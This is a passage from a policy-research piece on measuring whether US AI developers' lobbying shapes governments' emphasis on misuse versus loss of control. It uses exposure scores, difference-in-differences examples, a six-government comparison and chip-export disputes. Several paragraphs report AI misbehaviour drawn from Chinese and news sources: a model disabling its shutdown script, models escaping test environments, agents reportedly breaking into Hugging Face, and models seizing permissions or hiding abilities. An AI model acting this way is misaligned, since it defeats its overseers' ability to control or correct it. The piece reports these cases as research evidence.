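| Use of US models in government and the economy | Dependence | Contracts are scattered across many offices |

Disclosure rules also differ, so simply adding up the public records would make the most open government look like the most exposed. American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying, but the US government keeps no general public log of officials' meetings. Britain publishes ministers' meetings but not what companies spend on their own lobbyists. The EU publishes some information on both.

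To combine indicators with different units, the researcher can convert each to a standard score:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is government $i$'s figure on indicator $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ is the average across governments, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the governments vary. Suppose that governments average 20 recorded meetings a year, with a standard deviation of 10, and two testing agreements, with a standard deviation of 1. A government with 35 meetings and one agreement scores 1.5 on meetings and −1 on agreements. Its contact score is 0.25, close to average, but it would be 0.67 if meetings counted double. The weights are a matter of judgement, so it's worth reporting whether the result holds under different ones.

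Exposure can also result from a government's priorities. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for advanced AI models praised Britain's AI Security Institute in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that it had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using its own head-hunters, trips to California and unusually high pay. Britain sought this exposure, possibly because its officials were already worried about AI risks.

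Contact that a company starts for commercial reasons provides a better test. For instance, OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, and South Korea is one of its largest markets for paid subscriptions. A researcher could compare South Korean policy before and after that date, as long as the government's growing interest in AI hadn't helped attract the company.

Governments can also be exposed to US developers by depending on their models. Meeting logs would not record this dependence. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked members of the public about Consult, an AI tool for analysing responses to government consultations. They worried that using a US company's model might bring political bias, higher costs or undue influence. Their concerns point to this kind of exposure but do not show that any of these effects occurred.

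### Who answers consultations, and whether governments listen

Submissions are the easiest indicator to count, but a study of three countries shows why the count can mislead. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI with two from early 2024, Colombia's on a national AI roadmap and the United States' on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The table shows the responses they counted, grouped by type of respondent.

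| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses counted | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Business | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities and research groups | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Government bodies | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Other | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Among organisations alone, business supplied 48 per cent of the Australian responses and 46 per cent of the American ones. When individuals are included, business's share appears two and a half times as large in Australia as in the United States, but nearly all of that difference comes from the number of individuals who wrote in. The Colombian figures aren't comparable, because the ministry's form asked each person about their work, so a professor writing privately could count as academia.

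The number of submissions also depends on how officials run a consultation. Australia received 510 (some confidential), or about 19 per million people, compared with about 1 per million in the United States and 1.4 in Colombia. Australia allowed two months and held public meetings, while Colombia allowed nine days. Aaronson and Moreno add that Australia's consultation overlapped with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, which may have made people more willing to comment.

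Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed and consulted the public and acknowledged the comments, but that none was truly responsive. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content, although the ministry says it incorporated relevant contributions. The US agency said it had listened but didn't show how the comments affected its report.

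The verdict seems harsh on Australia, whose interim response linked particular measures to written submissions. The government responded to suggestions from an anonymous individual, an insurance association and the American software company Salesforce, among others, and announced a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. It later moved away from binding rules. According to *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (2025), an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, the industry minister said in October 2025 that the government would rely on voluntary frameworks.

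The study doesn't test company influence, because it doesn't compare what firms requested with what they got. If officials largely ignored everyone's comments, the number of company submissions is a poor measure of how much companies influenced them. Companies also had ways to reach officials other than submitting comments. Colombia's ministry had consulted industry leaders before it asked the public, and Australian ministers held three roundtables with 64 participants, whose names the government did not release.

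### Difference-in-differences

Once a researcher has measured exposure, the standard way to study a shift is *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in governments whose exposure rose with the change in governments whose exposure did not:

$$\text{DiD} = (\bar{Y}_{E,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{E,\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{U,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{U,\text{before}})$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the average share of official risk passages that are about misuse. $E$ stands for the governments whose exposure rose, and $U$ for the others. In this invented example, developers open offices in the $E$ countries and begin regular meetings with their governments just after year 3.

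| Share of risk passages on misuse | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rose after year 3 | 27% | 35% | 55% |
| Exposure stayed low | 23% | 25% | 37% |
| Gap between the groups | 4 points | 10 points | 18 points |

The misuse share rose 20 points in the first group after the developers arrived and 12 points in the other group without them, so the estimated effect is 8 points. A researcher who looked only at the first group would have attributed all 20 points to the developers, and one who compared the groups only in year 5 would have attributed 18.

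The estimate is right only if the misuse share would have risen by the same number of points in both groups without the developers. Nobody can observe this, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. The gap had already grown by 6 points between years 1 and 3, before the developers came. If it would have grown by another 6 points anyway, the developers account for only 2 of the 8 points.

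The estimated effect also depends on whether changes are compared in percentage points or as percentage growth. The less exposed group's share grew by 48 per cent between years 3 and 5. If the more exposed group's share had grown by the same percentage, it would have reached about 52 per cent, leaving an effect of roughly 3 points. The researcher should therefore say in advance whether the groups' shares are assumed to change by the same number of points or by the same percentage.

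When exposure rises by degrees, a regression can make a similar comparison:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta E_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $\alpha_i$ captures what is permanently different about government $i$, and $\gamma_t$ captures the effect of events that touched every government in year $t$, such as the release of a powerful model. $E_{it}$ is the government's exposure that year, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the variation the other terms don't explain, and $\beta$ is the change in the misuse share that accompanies one extra unit of exposure.

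Developers arrive in different countries in different years. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that, in such cases, this kind of regression partly compares newly exposed governments with those exposed earlier. If developers' influence builds up slowly, the earlier group is still changing, and the estimate can be badly wrong. It is safer to compare each newly exposed government only with those that developers haven't yet reached.

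The data for this comparison don't exist yet. MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses the AGORA collection, which is mostly American, so a researcher would have to code comparable documents from each government. *Missing Persons* examines whether governments consulted their citizens on national AI strategies. It draws on data for 68 countries and the EU, which could supply a starting list. Hundreds of coded passages from one government would still count as one case, because the same few officials may have written them all.

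### Choosing cases when there are few governments

With only a handful of governments to compare, researchers have to control for other influences mainly through their choice of cases rather than through statistics. In a *most-similar* design, the researcher picks governments that are alike in everything that might affect the priority except exposure to developers. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are good candidates because they share intelligence, so their officials have probably seen many of the same assessments of AI-assisted weapons. New Zealand has had much less contact with frontier developers than Britain. If both governments stressed misuse equally and began at about the same time, shared intelligence would be a better explanation than lobbying.

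No two governments match perfectly. New Zealand, for example, has a smaller security service and no large AI institute, so it may write less about every AI risk. Comparing each risk's share of a document's risk passages, rather than the number of passages, partly corrects for this, but the share is very unstable when a document has only five such passages.

A *most-different* design compares governments that share an outcome but little else. The United States and China both warn about AI-assisted weapons, but US developers lobby only the American government. This rules out the claim that a government will worry about such weapons only if US developers persuade it to. US developers may still have persuaded the American government, because two governments can adopt the same priority for different reasons.

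In a most-similar design, the researcher should choose governments by their exposure before looking at their priorities. A researcher who studied only governments that put misuse first would find that most had met OpenAI, but governments that put jobs or discrimination first may have met OpenAI just as often.

### What six governments stress

The table lists six governments' positions in official texts, roughly in order of contact with US developers. Nobody has published a full exposure score, so the order is a judgement based on where the companies are and whom they are known to meet.

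| Government | Text | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Testing for cyberattacks and weapons; a section on biosecurity | A section on research into how models work |
| Britain | Prime minister's four guardrails, November 2026 | "Bad actors", at the end of the fourth | Human control, in first place |
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks, two of four named risks | Loss of control, one of the four |
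| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Malicious use and national security, on a list of six | Loss of control, on the same list |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026 | General safety duties for the largest systems | The same general duties |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | A section on AI's threat to cybersecurity | A guiding principle, plus a passage on models that disobey or deceive |

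The EU's Code, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, has the most detailed definitions. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its lead drafters assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

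The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals changed. Manipulation could be coded as misuse, since a propagandist might use a model to deceive voters, or as loss of control, since a model might deceive people for its own ends. Misuse therefore accounts for two or three of the four risks, depending on the coder.

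The drafting history could help show whether companies influenced the list of risks. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Two of them, large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, are no longer separate items in the final text, which puts AI that creates or improves AI under loss of control and mentions discrimination only among the broader risks that companies should consider. Some critics attribute this kind of narrowing to companies. The experts took comments from developers, civil society and other specialists over several rounds, so a researcher could check who asked to remove discrimination from the main list, and when.

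China's framework has gone through three versions, so researchers can track changes over time. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee under the country's internet regulator, released the first in September 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this version already warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (Geopolitechs) reports that it also covered malicious actors' access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons.

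Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, expanded on both subjects. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the framework's warning that "extremists or terrorists" could use AI to acquire know-how and even make weapons. The new version also added a principle of preventing loss of control. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the framework addresses these risks by calling for developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" in extreme situations.

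The framework doesn't rank these dangers against each other. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, but the grade depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. A researcher who measured priorities by law rather than guidance would rank both misuse by terrorists and misalignment well below control of political content.

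In September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gave more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. It warns that AI lets people with little skill launch complex cyberattacks, and that agents pursuing a legitimate task may start attacks on their own. It also describes models that take permissions without authorisation, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. This version is guidance too, but in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme by China's state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators could still use it to judge companies.

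These texts don't support a simple link between exposure to US developers and a focus on misuse. Britain has close contact with US developers and put human control first, while China has very little and has warned about terrorists with AI-assisted weapons. The most useful comparison is between the EU's Code and China's Framework 2.0, which appeared two months apart. US developers could comment on the Code and had no known part in the Chinese framework, but both texts cover weapons misuse and loss of control.

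Changes over time support the same conclusion. Between early 2025 and late 2026, Britain went from announcing a criminal misuse team to putting human control first. In the same period, China covered agents that escape control in more detail, and Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Britain has a great deal of contact with US developers and China has almost none, so a common cause, such as more capable agents, is a more likely explanation for both shifts than lobbying.

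But this is weak evidence because the documents are so different. The EU's is a compliance code, Britain's is a prime minister's statement and China's is a technical committee's guidance. The American Plan is also 16 months older than the British statement, and models changed a great deal in between, so a newer American text might look more like Britain's. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it isn't law.

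### Why the comparison can mislead

Security alliances are the most serious problem, because the governments most exposed to US developers also tend to share intelligence and adversaries with the United States. Suppose ten governments are US allies and ten aren't, and eight of the allies but only two of the non-allies have high exposure. Every ally devotes 60 per cent of its risk passages to misuse and every non-ally devotes 40 per cent, whatever its exposure. The ten highly exposed governments will average 56 per cent and the other ten 44 per cent. Exposure will appear to add 12 percentage points, even though it has no effect in this example.

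Comparing allies only with other allies removes the false difference. But only two of the ten allies in the example have low exposure, so the result would depend heavily on those two. Alliances can also change at the same time as exposure, for example when a government signs a security agreement with the United States and a testing agreement with Anthropic in the same month. Comparing governments could not then separate the effects of alliance and exposure, so the researcher would need internal documents.

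**China** can help to test claims about American developers because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. But its government isn't free of company influence. Sheehan and Singer note that Alibaba and Huawei are among the contributors named in Framework 2.0. The comparison therefore can't test the broader claim that AI companies shape the priorities of the governments they deal with.

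China also has a powerful security service with its own view of the threat. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His concern is about cyberattacks and comes from rivalry with the United States. Some American developers give similar warnings, but there is no sign that he got his from their lobbyists.

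Even so, news of American models reaches Beijing. TC260 attributes some of its examples of disobedient AI to industry reports. In one, a model altered or disabled a script meant to shut it down, which closely resembles a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. In another, models broke out of a test environment and into real systems. In a similar incident in July 2026, according to The Straits Times, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If these were TC260's sources, American developers affected the Chinese framework through their models' behaviour, which added concern about misalignment.

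**Shared vocabulary** can make governments appear to have all listened to the same companies. China, India and South Korea joined Britain, the United States and the EU in signing the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which mentioned both intentional misuse and problems of control. The International AI Safety Report has since given officials a common set of categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities, and the EU's Code states that its list of four risks takes "international approaches" into account.

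Experts also carry ideas between countries. In February 2026, Tsinghua University's security centre met the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich to discuss terrorists' and criminals' use of AI. The centre published a set of essays on the subject the next month, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026). That meeting came too late to affect Framework 2.0, but earlier ones could have. If a later Chinese text resembled an American one on this point, the think tanks would be a more likely channel than a developer's lobbyists.

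The formats developers use for their safety documents also spread. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the two main documents the Code requires resemble the safety policies and model reports developers already published. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. A government could therefore adopt an American developer's way of describing risk from a domestic company, and a count of its meetings with OpenAI would not show this.

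Governments may also use the same words for different things. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds that California's SB 53, a US Senate bill and the EU's Code all use the term "loss of control", but that there is no shared understanding of what it means in practice. The problem is worse across languages. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. The ordinary Chinese word, *shikong*, can mean either that something has stopped working as intended or that people can no longer manage it.

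Framework 2.0 introduces its passage about terrorists and weapons with a heading that warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" in that field. A keyword search for "loss of control" would count this as misalignment, although it is plainly about misuse. Coders should therefore read the passages in the original language and decide who or what causes the harm.

**Simultaneous lobbying** can hide developers' influence, because the large developers lobby many governments at once. In the difference-in-differences example, the less exposed governments' misuse share rose by 12 points. Suppose 5 of those points came from developers' arguments, which reached officials through summits and the press. Without those arguments, the share would have risen by 7 points, so the developers' effect on the exposed governments would be 13 points, not the estimated 8. If developers had influenced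 every government equally, the estimated effect would be zero.

Researchers can address this problem by using differences in what a developer asks of each government. If a company stresses biological weapons to one government and cyberattacks to another, its influence should move each government towards the danger it heard more about. A summit or a shared report would tend to move both in the same direction. The researcher would have to record how each government ranked the two dangers before the company made its case, since a good lobbyist talks to officials about what already worries them.

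## Separating company influence from officials' own security concerns

Security officials' job is to look for hostile people, and AI developers have commercial reasons to talk about such people too. If a government puts misuse first, it is doing what both groups wanted, so its choice can't show which group it listened to.

Researchers can separate the two influences by collecting disputes in which security officials and companies wanted different things, and checking which side won. Suppose that an intelligence agency wants developers to guard their models as a defence contractor guards weapons designs, and developers object to the cost. If the government imposes the rule, company influence was too weak to stop it. Dropping the rule would suggest that the companies had more influence, although a tight budget or a trade deal could also explain the decision.

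Researchers can easily bias this test. They should choose the disputes before looking up the results, because press coverage favours disputes that ended dramatically. They also need evidence of what security officials wanted that is independent of the final rule, because inferring officials' wishes from the rule will always make it seem that they got what they wanted.

The table covers four issues on which the two groups' interests conflict. *Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

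| Issue | What a security-driven government would do | What a company-driven government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of AI chips | Restrict sales to adversaries, even if American firms lose revenue | Allow sales if it follows chipmakers, or restrict them if it follows American buyers of chips |
| Theft of model weights | Set a minimum level of protection and inspect it | Accept voluntary promises and offer developers help against spies |
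| Openly released weights | Restrict dangerous releases, unless it thinks open American models weaken China | Restrict releases if it follows closed developers, or allow them if it follows open ones |
| Models used inside the company | Demand notice of dangerous capabilities as soon as they exist | Apply its rules only from public release |

### What officials believed before developers lobbied them

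Three earlier American documents help show what security officials wanted: the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the October 2022 chip controls and President Biden's October 2023 executive order.

Congress created the Commission in 2018. Its interim report in 2019 already recommended wider export controls and better protection of research against state espionage, according to TechNode's *US should extend export ban, bump AI spending* (2019). The final report, in March 2021, warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*, the Commission wanted the Netherlands and Japan to align their export controls with America's, and limits on use to keep high-end American chips out of "malicious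 AI applications". It did not call for a complete break, and Klein quotes its view that America could compete without "severing all technology commerce".

This is weaker evidence than it looks that officials worried about misuse before companies told them to, because five of the Commission's 15 members came from large technology companies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* lists Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chair, and its other members include Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Schmidt signed the report's opening letter with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence (Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*). Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, also spoke for the whole group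 when they presented the findings to Congress. The published text therefore can't show which commissioner raised a given concern.

The report still shows that the worry about misuse came before OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying in 2023. Neither developer had a seat, though Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. The report can't show that the worry arose without any company's help. For evidence of that, a researcher can look to February 2016, two months after OpenAI was founded. That month the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that wider use of AI could increase vulnerability to cyberattack and help foreign weapons programmes. He also mentioned accidents and unemployment.

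The chip controls of 7 October 2022 are a cleaner baseline for officials' own security concerns because they hurt Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Nvidia had warned investors weeks earlier that such limits could cost it about $400 million in sales in one quarter. But the controls addressed a rival state with large data centres, so they don't show that officials already ranked the risk of a terrorist using a chatbot above the risk of a model escaping human control.

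Biden's 2023 order compared those dangers, at least implicitly. It defined the models that concerned the government by three abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. By then, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had negotiated voluntary commitments with the White House. The order is therefore weak evidence of what officials thought on their own, though it is a good baseline for measuring what later administrations dropped.

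### Chip export controls

The best-documented conflict between security concerns and sales is over chips, since nearly every step has a date. Which of the two prevails is related to how a government ranks misuse and misalignment, but it is a separate question.

| Date | Decision | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts advanced chips | Supporters of controls |
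| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits | Supporters of controls |
| July 2025 | The administration allows the H20 again | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 | Nvidia |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department puts the H200 decision into its rules | Nvidia |
| July 2026 | Three bills on chip controls enter the Senate's defence bill | Supporters of controls |
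| November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens overseas access to advanced computing | Supporters of controls |

Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) recounts that officials kept expanding the export controls for about three years before Trump announced his approval of H200 exports to China. Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026) puts the H200's performance at roughly six times the H20's and describes the approval as a win for Nvidia, which had sought the president's favour for months.

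The official reasons deserve as much attention as the decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced the change in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). It would consider applications case by case if the sales did not reduce supply to American customers, the buyer screened its own customers and an independent laboratory tested the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long made the similar argument that restrictions would give Huawei a protected market in China.

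Officials may have adopted a company's framing on a security question here, but that framing was nearly the opposite of the one in the claim about misuse. It emphasised the danger of losing customers over what hostile users might do with American technology. Money and diplomacy could also explain the decision. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that Trump wanted the government to get 25 per cent of the revenue, and that a 25 per cent tariff arrived alongside the rule. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had linked resuming H20 sales to trade talks over rare earth minerals.

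In 2026 Congress moved the other way. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that three measures on chips had entered the annual defence bill. Huang resigned in November over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the chip buyer Megaspeed. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the House speaker, Mike Johnson, as saying that same day that he saw a "developing consensus" for limits.

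The order of events shows that work on the export measures began before the scandal, though the scandal may have kept them from failing. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that White House officials were already giving congressional staff feedback on export measures in late October. The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November, a week after Huang's resignation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). They had not yet become law.

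Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) quotes Scott as saying at that day's hearing that "Profit will never come before patriotism". The line describes the conflict of interests exactly, but a senator's televised remark after a spy scandal is poor evidence of what he wanted in July. The administration's account is no easier to use. In Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a White House spokesman said its policy had been "very consistent", although it had blocked the H20 and allowed it again within three months. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reports that the Treasury and Commerce secretaries disagreed over the exports. A researcher should record each office's position separately, because the government may not have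 had a single position.

Nvidia changed its message under pressure. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared Huang's opening statement to House investigators on 1 December with the one he gave the Senate two days later. The House statement warned that restrictions would help Huawei. The Senate statement left this out and said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics." This sequence fits Nvidia copying Congress's framing much better than Nvidia shaping it. Someone who compared only the Senate statement with the bills would find growing agreement between Nvidia and Congress, and might credit Nvidia for it.

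Supporters of controls won, then lost to Nvidia, and by late 2026 were winning again. A government driven purely by security concerns or purely by companies would not have behaved like this. The strongest evidence of company influence comes from April to July 2025, when the president was the same and no public intelligence suggested that China had become less dangerous. Internal papers from those three months would be better evidence than later speeches.

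### Protecting model weights from theft

Developers and security agencies both want to keep foreign spies away from model weights. Their interests conflict over who decides how much protection is enough, who inspects it and who pays. Strong protection is expensive, and it slows research by limiting which employees can use a model and how. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for American defence agencies, set out five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

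In July 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government that included investing in protecting unreleased model weights. Biden's executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report how they were protecting their weights. Neither set a minimum security standard. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to start complying.

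The AI Action Plan then directed defence and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but lets them choose the level of security. In late 2026 Congress was still debating bills on advanced AI, and no federal statute set a general minimum level of security outside defence contracts.

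This record is consistent with company influence, but it is weak evidence of it. The rule that Trump's officials withdrew also limited chip sales to most of the world, and those limits drew most of the industry's anger, so the part about model weights may have been dropped only because it was in the same rule. No public document shows a security agency asking for a minimum standard and being overruled. Agencies may have preferred informal cooperation, which gives them access to the companies without a fight over legal powers. Unless a researcher finds a written request for tougher protection, this dispute should count for very little as evidence of company influence.

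### Limits on openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A developer that sells access to closed models therefore has a commercial reason to warn about misuse of open ones. If such warnings had driven American policy, the effect should be easiest to see in restrictions on open weights.

The US government never imposed these restrictions on open weights. Biden's 2023 order asked the Commerce Department to study the question. After the consultation that Aaronson and Moreno examined, the department advised in July 2024 against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights. Six months later the Action Plan encouraged open models, partly because their spread abroad would extend American influence.

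This counts against the idea that closed developers' talk of misuse captured American policy, but it leaves open whether other companies' arguments did. Meta published its models' weights and, like the investors at Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against limits on releasing them. Security officials had their own reasons to oppose such limits, especially after DeepSeek released its R1 model openly in January 2025. If users abroad were going to adopt a free model, many officials wanted it to be American.

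Company positions also moved closer together. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic was the only major company that had not directly signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, so a researcher has to look up what each company asked for at each date rather than assume that a closed developer wants limits on its open rivals.

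### Duties covering models used inside the company

Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, to write code and do research. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, unless they steal it. Any duty that covers internal use must therefore be justified by another danger, such as misalignment, theft or misuse by the developer's own staff. Of the four issues, internal use provides the closest test of whether companies persuaded governments to look only at outsiders.

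A government driven by its own security concerns would also want developers to report dangerous models before release. An intelligence agency, for example, would want to know about a model that can break into power stations as soon as it exists. Biden's order partly provided for this by requiring companies to report when they trained a large model or planned to. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal all of it, so the revocation is weak evidence of what developers thought of the reporting duty.

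California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency services office. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that had signed up to federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules, which would have weakened California's own requirements.

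Britain's prime minister put human control first in November 2026 but only asked companies to be transparent. This is consistent with a government that formed its own view of the danger but was cautious with companies about the remedy. California's law requires developers to monitor their own models, which is harder to explain if developers had convinced legislators that the danger came only from outsiders.

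### Companies that disagree and governments that change

Companies often lobby against each other, which helps researchers because a government can't side with all of them at once. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before shipping to countries such as China. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among the bill's supporters, Nvidia as an opponent, and Meta and Google as silent.

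The supporters' interests were partly commercial. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* explains that the bill would have given cloud companies preferential access to scarce chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the bill would block even chips that posed no threat to national security. Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* reports that White House officials told Banks the bill would achieve little because the Commerce Department already regulated exports.

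Congress left the bill out of that year's defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. The result shows that three powerful companies with a national security argument could lose, but not that Nvidia's spending was the reason, because the White House also sided with Nvidia and may have held the same view without Nvidia's lobbying.

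A trade association's position can hide these splits. In a September 2026 letter, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members included Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove the three chip bills from the new defence package. Anthropic supported all three bills and left the council over the letter, Axios reported. A researcher who assigned the council's position to every member would have recorded Anthropic as opposing bills it was lobbying for. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still arguing that America should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, while Nvidia's Huang defended licensed sales (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)).

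With enough such disputes, a researcher can see whose side the government usually takes. In an invented example, two developers take opposite positions on 12 issues. The security agency agrees with developer A on six of them and with developer B on the other six. The government follows the agency on 10 of the 12 and departs from it once in each developer's favour, so each developer wins six times. Decisions made by coin toss would match the agency's view on 10 or more issues only about 2 per cent of the time. The agency's view therefore predicts the decisions well, and knowing which developer asked for what doesn't improve the prediction. A real set of disputes would rarely be so balanced, because some companies agree with security agencies far more often than others.

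Changes of government also provide evidence when the companies' message stays the same. Nvidia made much the same case against export controls to the Biden and Trump administrations, but the Biden administration tightened them and Trump's eventually loosened them. Nvidia's message alone can't explain the change in policy, so the explanation must include something that differed, such as the new officials' beliefs or Nvidia's access to the president.

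This reasoning is less helpful when policy survives an election. Under both presidents, Anthropic wanted the government to test models for biological and cyber risks, and both administrations kept such tests. Company influence could explain this, but so could the concerns of career security staff, who also stayed in their jobs. An election can't separate these explanations because it replaces ministers but leaves both lobbyists and civil servants in place. A researcher would need a reorganisation that removed the security staff while company contacts continued, or the reverse.

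The companies' message must also have stayed the same. Companies borrow each administration's language, as OpenAI and Google did with Trump's talk of dominance, so a researcher should compare what they requested rather than how they phrased it.

### Experiments on officials

In an experiment, the researcher randomly chooses which message each official receives, so differences in what officials do afterwards can't come from their earlier beliefs, except by chance. Schiff and Schiff (2023) report the most relevant experiment in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they presented AI as a matter of technological competition or ethics.

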